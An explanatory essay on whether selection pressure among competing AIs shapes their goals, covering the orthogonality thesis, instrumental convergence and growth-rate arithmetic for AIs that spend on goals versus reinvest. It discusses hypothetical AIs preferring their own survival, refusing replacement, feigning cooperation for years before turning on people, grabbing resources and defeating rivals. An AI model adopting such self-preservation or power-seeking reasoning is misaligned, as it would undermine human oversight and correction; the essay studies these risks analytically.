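Selection does not always favour intelligence either. A reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and that easy copying might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents over a few clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could easily change their environment faster than they could adapt. But simple agents can live off more capable ones, as Tierra's parasites did, and the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market evolved to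 reason less. Both settings were much simpler than the environments Land has in mind, so these results do not rule out his prediction for those environments.

Land's argument is also partly about what we ought to value. He calls ordinary human priorities "monkey business". Pollack replies that if nature contains no higher purposes, he is free to choose his own, and he would choose the health and happiness of human societies. This reply seems right, because even if intelligence is bound to win, no one is obliged to prefer it.

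### Goals that change without competition

Intelligence might affect goals even if an AI has no rivals. In *The obliqueness thesis*, Taylor (2024) rejects both strong orthogonality and the "diagonality thesis", her name for the idea that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same. Some parts of a mind are "oblique", meaning they change with intelligence but do not all converge.

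Taylor argues that an agent has to express its goals in terms of what it thinks exists. If it discovers that its basic categories were wrong, it has to translate its old goals into new terms, and she knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this. Suppose an AI values the welfare of persons and then learns that it can copy, merge and pause minds. It has to decide whether two identical copies count as one person or two, and its original goal may not determine the answer.

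*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* combines two arguments that apply in different circumstances. The first is that an AI could revise its goal because its concepts had changed, which could happen to a lone AI without any selection. The second is an argument from selection, about losing a race, and it requires at least two AIs.

### Three questions about goals and intelligence

The dispute is easier to follow if we separate what is possible from what people will build and what will last.

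| Question | What the answer depends on | How selection matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible? | What kinds of mind can exist | It does not. |
| Which combinations will developers produce? | Training methods, data and developers' aims | Developers choose which systems to copy and improve. |
| Which combinations will last under competition? | The cost of each goal, the accuracy of copying and the number of rivals | It may make some combinations more common and eliminate others. |

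The argument from selection cannot refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, because an AI that competitors destroyed after a day would still have been possible. The argument also depends on something like the weak form being true. Selection can act on goals only if AIs have different goals, and Berglas's own story begins with several superintelligent paperclip makers, so it assumes that a superintelligence can have that goal.

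Bostrom's paper leaves room for selection to affect which goals are common. He says we could expect an intelligent alien to care about food, injury or its offspring because it had evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. He also lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want: from its designers' intentions, from motives it may have inherited from a copied human brain, or from what it would need whatever its goal. Selection would give a fourth way, but only for AIs with a suitable history.

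A weak thesis about possibility does not show that AI is dangerous. As one of Berglas's readers remarked, an AI that wants paperclips for only a nanosecond is no threat. An AI is dangerous only if someone builds it and its goal lasts long enough to do harm. If it could do that harm in a week, the effects of a century of competition would not matter.

### Two routes to self-preservation

An AI could try to survive because survival helps it achieve something else. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi for as long as possible will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's description of AI drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", but thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People with many different goals file tax returns to avoid trouble, without having any urge to file them.

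This route can occur in a single AI, but only if the AI has a goal that extends into the future and enough foresight to see that being switched off would interfere with that goal. A developer might avoid it by building an AI whose goal is to complete one task and then shut down.

Limiting the size of the goal may not be enough. Bostrom considers an AI that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that it had counted correctly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would have no reason to stop if it lost nothing it cared about by checking.

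The other route is selection. If AIs that keep themselves running leave more copies, and the copies inherit this tendency, selection may produce a population of AIs that value survival or copying for its own sake. No individual AI has to understand why the tendency spreads, just as Tierra's programs exploited one another without foresight.

The two kinds of self-preservation could look the same from the outside, but they would lead to different behavior in some situations. Suppose developers offer to replace an AI with a more capable successor that has exactly the same goal. An AI that wants to survive only for the sake of that goal should accept once it trusts the offer, while one that values its own continuation might refuse. Bostrom argues that software able to copy itself may care little about preserving any particular copy and more about preserving its goals.

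Selection would not necessarily make an AI refuse to be deleted, since the members of Shulman's superorganisms would readily sacrifice themselves for their group. An evolved AI might want its lineage to continue and not mind its own deletion.

Selection also differs from instrumental reasoning in that it needs rivals. Some instrumental reasons may be strongest without them. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent singleton with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources without limit. It could send out a single self-copying spacecraft and eventually colonise a large part of the universe, using few resources compared with what it would gain. He is less sure that this holds for a superintelligence with rivals, since others may already hold the resources and trying to take them could start a fight. A lone AI might therefore expand more aggressively than one with competitors.

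### Zador and LeCun's argument

In 2019 Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that because AI did not evolve, it has no reason to share an animal's drives for survival and dominance. Bostrom would agree in part, since he also rejects the assumption that an AI must have humanlike motives. He thinks designers could build an AI that does not value its own survival as an end.

Zador and LeCun's point answers the argument from selection for a lone AI that people have designed and trained. That AI has no ancestors that survived at the expense of rivals, so it lacks the history that made animals selfish. The point is weaker for AIs that have been competing for some time, because a population can start to evolve even if it has not evolved before. Even then, selection might favour docility if people control the copying, as Boudry and Friederich argue.

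It does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not depend on AI having evolved. A chess program has no hunger or fear, yet it protects its queen because losing the queen would make it more likely to lose the game. An AI that could plan in the wider world might protect its power supply for the same kind of reason. Bostrom's pi calculator might cooperate with people for years and then turn against them if it came to expect that doing so would let it calculate more digits.

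To answer this argument, Zador and LeCun would need to show, for example, that the AIs people actually build will have only short tasks, or will value human instructions more than finishing any task. These are design features, and an AI could lack them whether or not it evolved.

### What a goal costs in growth

Berglas's story depends on paperclips slowing an AI down. Suppose two equally capable AIs each earn 10% a year on their resources. The first reinvests everything. The second spends a tenth of its earnings on paperclips and so grows by 9%. If they start equal, the ratio between them after a century is

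(1.10/1.09)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5

The second AI's share of their combined resources falls from 50% to about 29%, but its own resources still grow about 5,500-fold. Like Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, it could therefore fall behind without dying out.

A head start could also outweigh the difference for a long time. If the second AI began with 2.6 times the resources of the first, about what it would gain from ten years of growth at 10% a year, it would still be slightly ahead after a century. One of Berglas's readers argued that AIs are likely to compete only if they arise at almost the same time, because an AI with a lead would try to stop others from catching up.

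Shulman has given a more general reply. An agent that cares about the long run can postpone its spending, grow as fast as a rival that cares only about growth, and pursue its own goal later, so competition need not remove that goal.

Suppose each AI in the example starts with 1 unit of resources. Over the century, the AI that grows at 9% spends about 614 units on paperclips and finishes with about 5,529. If it reinvests everything instead, it finishes with about 13,781. It could then spend 614 units at once and still have about 13,167. If the price of paperclips had not changed, it would have bought the same number and kept more than twice the resources.

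An AI that wants paperclips but postpones making them would reinvest everything, and so would an AI that wants only power, so the two would grow at the same rate. Selection could then favour neither goal over the other, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised about Hanson's evolved desires.

A reader of Berglas's essay pointed out that an AI that wants power might be less patient than one that wants to make paperclips. It might value a 25% chance of ultimate power today as highly as a 50% chance tomorrow, and so take risks that a patient paperclip maker would avoid. Wanting power for its own sake therefore does not guarantee the best strategy for getting it.

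### When patience is not enough

The reply fails if the AI is too impatient. Let g be the annual rate of growth, and let d be the value the AI places on a paperclip next year compared with one today. If the cost of a paperclip stays the same, waiting is worthwhile when

(1 + g)d > 1

With growth of 10%, d has to be above about 0.91 for waiting to be worthwhile. The reader's example of a patient AI values one paperclip today as much as two in a hundred years, which makes d about 0.993, so it would wait. If it also faced a chance h of being destroyed each year, it would wait only while (1 + g)(1 − h)d was above 1, so an annual risk above about 8.5% would give even this AI reason to make its paperclips now.

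Other goals cannot be postponed. An AI that cares about people alive today has to keep them alive every year and cannot make up for a famine by producing extra food a century later. Another of Berglas's readers worried that an AI built to be friendly to people would therefore grow more slowly than one without that constraint.

How much more slowly depends on whether the cost rises as the AI grows. If it always spends 1% of its resources on people, it falls behind by a factor of 2.5 in a century, as before. If it spends a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of what it had at the start, the result is very different. Its resources after T years are

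1.1ᵀ − 0.01 × (1.1ᵀ − 1)/0.1 = 0.9 × 1.1ᵀ + 0.1

An AI that reinvests everything would have 1.1ᵀ, so its proportional lead would level off at about 11%. An AI could therefore keep a fixed number of people alive and still compete for a very long time. This would be harder if the human population grew as fast as the AI, or if an 11% advantage were enough to win a war.

A goal can also use up resources while the AI is waiting to pursue it. Bostrom mentions that an agent might simplify its goals if storing or processing part of them took more resources than that part was likely to be worth. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar point about the computing power an AI needs to keep track of what counts as a paperclip. But a small reduction in growth takes a long time to matter. If a goal reduced an AI's annual growth from 10% to 9.99%, a rival still growing at 10% would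 be less than 1% larger after a century and about 2.5 times as large after 10,000 years.

For patience to work, a time must also come when the AI can safely use its resources for its goal. If a rival can always take resources from an AI that stops reinvesting, the AI may put off making paperclips forever. It would still have its goal, but the goal would have no effect on the world beyond the AI's own growth. People who hoped the AI would eventually do something better than compete endlessly would be no better off than if it had wanted only to grow.

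Competition among AIs might end if one defeated all the others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection to its argument, because an AI with a trivial goal would only have to win once. It replies that the winner would still need great intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. That is probably true, but an AI whose goal was to make paperclips could do all of this in order to make more paperclips later. The work might leave it with fewer resources for paperclips, but no competitor with a different goal would be left to replace it.

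Finally, a patient AI's goal could change during the wait. If an error makes it want staples instead of paperclips, it will still reinvest everything, so selection will not correct the error. Selection would remove errors that made the AI impatient, but its other preferences could drift. An AI that cares what happens at the end of the wait therefore has to protect its goal itself.
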